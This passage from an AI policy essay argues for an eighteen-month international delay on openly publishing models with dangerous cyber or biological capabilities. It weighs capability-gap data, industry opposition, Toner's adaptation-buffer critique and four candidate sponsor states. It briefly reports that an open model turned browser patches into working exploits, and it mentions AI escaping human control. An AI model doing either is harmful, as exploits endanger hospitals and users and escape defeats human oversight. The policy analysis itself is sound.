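| AISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

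The two CAISI figures come from comparing release dates, since CAISI reported only which older American models GLM-5.2 matched. The estimates are close enough to support the argument about open release. With a gap of seven months, the hospitals in the example would still be exposed for five months. The trend is less clear, because the gap AISI measured had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months found in earlier tests, while the gap in general ability had widened slightly.

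None of these figures covers biological weapons, and they all come from a period when developers have been free to publish their weights. If an agreement stopped publication, open developers could no longer build on one another's newest work, so the gap might grow. But it might grow very little if several well-funded companies were already close to the threshold on their own.

The size of the gap also doesn't show whether the trailing model is harmless. Mozilla publishes repairs to the Firefox browser before most users receive them. GLM-5.3 was half a year behind the leading models in cyber ability, but in tests that Epoch AI reported on 29 October, it turned such repairs into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

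### Whether the holders would accept a delay

Including open release would make the agreement worth having but harder to reach. Chinese companies have won users around the world by publishing their models' weights. Beijing's proposed licences suggest that it might accept some limits, but the licences would not apply to technology that is already public, which gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rules become final. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is not stopping the flow of models now but is making clear that it can.

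Lawfare reports that in the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions on open models. They have a good argument about defence. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July attack, and its chief executive says a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic replies in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* that a hospital cannot change tactics in a week as criminals can.

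The eighteen-month delay is the best available compromise between these positions. It would not affect most open models, and defenders could still use the covered ones through paid access. Tech Policy Press published a similar argument that banning open models would be a terrible idea but that they should not be exempt from rules to reduce risk. The delay has to run from the first model with a given capability, because restarting it with every new model would make it permanent.

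Export controls alone are not enough. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that export controls work only at the right chokepoints. For the illustrative draft, the chokepoint is the moment before publication.

### What non-holders would give up and receive

Most governments would lose almost nothing by promising not to train a covered model. According to an article in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to afford to build a frontier model. Like Ireland when it renounced nuclear weapons in 1958, these governments would be giving up something they could not have made.

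They would give up more by promising not to acquire the weights. The same article expects these institutions to build on open models and adapt them to local languages and laws. Many governments are looking forward to the next free model. The illustrative draft would let them keep the models they have and would delay only new ones with dangerous abilities.

In return they would get paid access, warnings and help with defence. Aiken left this out, but a sponsor in 2026 could not, because most of the Assembly has been asking for access. The June order cut off customers everywhere without warning, so the agreement should also protect access by requiring notice before a government withdraws a service, except in an emergency. The holders would still decide what counts as an emergency.

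The time limit would also reduce the inequality that troubled Aiken's critics. The NPT permanently separated states that had tested a weapon before 1967 from all others. Under the illustrative draft, any state could train a model with a given capability once the restriction on it expired. But by then the leading companies would have moved on to new capabilities with their own restrictions, so the same few countries would usually be ahead.

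### The case against the nuclear model

The most developed objection is *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, an April 2025 essay by the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. Toner accepts that advanced AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks and that society is not ready. But she thinks a serious attempt to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading would fail and would damage freedom.

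She argues that developers spend more each year to train the best model, but once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. A policy can therefore target the frontier, which stays expensive, or a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, which becomes cheap. She asks readers to imagine that a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would at first watch a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

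Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a capability that first takes 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ four years later, roughly a quarter of what OpenAI used for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from 2025. To keep restricting the capability, governments would have to lower their limit 81-fold and supervise far more developers. The capability would also be hard to restrict after training, since Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier's performance within a year.

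Toner would instead use the time between a capability's first appearance and its spread, which she calls an adaptation buffer. In that time, governments could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to produce vaccines quickly, and help power companies and hospitals rework their security. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that restrictions become less feasible as the number of developers grows and that they also impede beneficial uses. *To defend against malicious AI* (2025), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, recommends AI systems that learn what normal activity looks like and respond when something departs from it.

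Other critics question the nuclear precedent. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute lists what enforcement has required, including an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Enforcement worked to some extent because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* claims that the NPT did not stop the spread of nuclear weapons and that a treaty would not control AI either.

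This last claim sets too high a standard for a treaty. In 1960 Indonesia's delegate warned that twenty or more states might soon be able to build nuclear weapons, and nine have them today. The treaty was only one reason for the difference, but slowing the spread was very valuable even though it did not stop.

Toner's objection is harder to answer. A permanent ban on a fixed capability can't be defended against it, but a temporary one might be. She supports limited efforts to postpone wide availability, and describes delaying open releases by a year or two as not so different from her own view. The illustrative draft has the form of a nonproliferation rule, but its purpose is to lengthen her adaptation buffer, so it is closer to Aiken's temporary amendment of October 1958 than to resolution 1665.

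A delay also keeps more options open, because governments can end it early if it proves unnecessary but cannot withdraw published weights. One reader who replied to Toner worried that switching to nonproliferation might be impossible after allowing models to spread. Another asked why states should not agree to slow the frontier itself and limit new computing power, which would give defenders more time before the next danger.

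Adaptation has limits too. Toner is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new dangers arrive within a few years, and she doubts that adaptation would work against AI that escapes human control. She also does not object to policies aimed at the frontier, such as controlling the chips for clusters that may contain hundreds of thousands of them. The illustrative draft does little to address loss of control because it leaves the holders free to build whatever they like, which only a prohibition like MIRI's would prevent.

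She also accuses some advocates of talking about terrorists when they are at least as worried about an AI takeover. A sponsor should avoid that mistake and present the text as a way to delay misuse. The holders share an interest in that. American and Chinese experts who have met since 2019 wrote a collection of essays for Brookings on whether their governments could coordinate against the misuse of AI by non-state groups. Neither government has endorsed the idea, but it gives a sponsor a better starting point than asking either to give up its lead.

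### Four possible sponsors

Ireland's main assets as a sponsor were its independence and its lack of any stake in nuclear weapons. Capri (2026), in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*, argues that it now falls to middle powers to build AI safety frameworks, but most of those he has in mind rely heavily on American technology companies. The table compares Canada, which he names as one of these middle powers, with Israel, Singapore and Switzerland, which he does not name.

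| | Canada | Israel | Singapore | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence from the United States | Low: a NATO ally that sells most of its exports there | Low: relies on American arms and diplomatic support | Medium: no mutual defence treaty, but needs American chips | Fairly high: neutral and outside NATO, but uses American technology |
| Frontier ambitions | Cohere trains its own large models | Start-ups, chip design and military AI | Models for regional languages, and a base for foreign firms | Publicly funded open models |
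| Technical credibility | Very high | High | Good, especially on safety testing | High |
| Diplomatic reach | Wide, strongest among Western states | Narrow | Wide among small states, with working ties to Washington and Beijing | Wide, with Geneva as a meeting place |
| What it would forgo | Cohere's freedom to train and publish covered models | Military and commercial freedom in a hostile region | Early use of the best open models, and some business from foreign developers | Its policy of publishing models in full |

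Israel is the weakest candidate. It never joined the NPT and is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so any nonproliferation text it sponsored would turn into a debate about Israel. It also opposed binding rules on autonomous weapons in 2026.

Canada has the best scientists for the task, including Yoshua Bengio, and it signed both the Finnish-Norwegian call and the Paris Declaration. Its difficulty would be winning China's trust. Franklin (2026) argues that China had good reason to distrust Western middle powers while they were firmly aligned with the United States, and that the recent rift between the United States and its allies gives these powers a better chance of being heard. He is writing mainly about Britain and the European Union, and admits that his argument relies heavily on hope. Canada's quarrels with the United States may have made it slightly more credible, but it is still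 not neutral.

Switzerland looks most like the Ireland of 1958. It has no military alliance, and much of the relevant diplomacy already takes place in Geneva. But in 2025 two of its universities and its national computing centre released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and code are public. The illustrative draft would not affect Apertus, which is far from the frontier, but a Swiss delegate would still have to explain why a country that treats openness as a public good wanted to restrict it. Switzerland also did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call.

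Singapore seems the best placed of the four. It founded the Forum of Small States at the UN, which has more than a hundred members, and it had already proposed a framework convention. But both superpowers can put pressure on it. According to Dechert, the American rules of November 2026 require extra licences for advanced chips sent to Singapore and four other countries where Washington fears diversion. The Manus case showed that China can also reach a company that has moved to Singapore. Being vulnerable to both sides might make Singapore look impartial, but it could also make it unwilling to press a text that either side disliked.

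### Whether talent helps a sponsor

Technical experts would help a sponsor draft the resolution. Aiken left the technical details to the nuclear powers, but that would be riskier for AI, where the definition of a covered model would determine almost all of a resolution's effect. A sponsor with its own evaluators could propose a threshold, test models against it and answer a company that called it unworkable. According to Capri, the United States and China have 61 per cent of the world's AI talent but more than 70 per cent of its AI investment, so other countries have a larger share of the talent than of the investment.

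AI talent also makes a sponsor's promise more meaningful than Ireland's was. Canada's promise not to train a covered model would matter to some extent, as a Swedish promise not to build a bomb would have in 1958.

Canada and Switzerland, however, would have a stake in AI that Ireland did not have in nuclear weapons. A Canadian delegation would hear from Cohere, and a Swiss one from its universities. If either proposed a threshold just above what its own developers could reach, or an exemption for open release, other governments would suspect a loophole. Their suspicion would be reasonable even if the delegation was honest, because outsiders could not tell an honest proposal from a self-serving one.

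A sponsor could reduce this problem by binding itself first. It could pass a law applying the eighteen-month rule to its own developers, and let foreign evaluators test their models. This would be a small burden at first, since none of the four has a developer at the frontier, but it would limit the sponsor's companies if they caught up. The sponsor could also share sponsorship, as Ireland did with Ghana and Morocco in 1960, with countries that have no AI industry to protect. The state with AI talent would do the technical work, and its partners could object if the text began to favour its companies.
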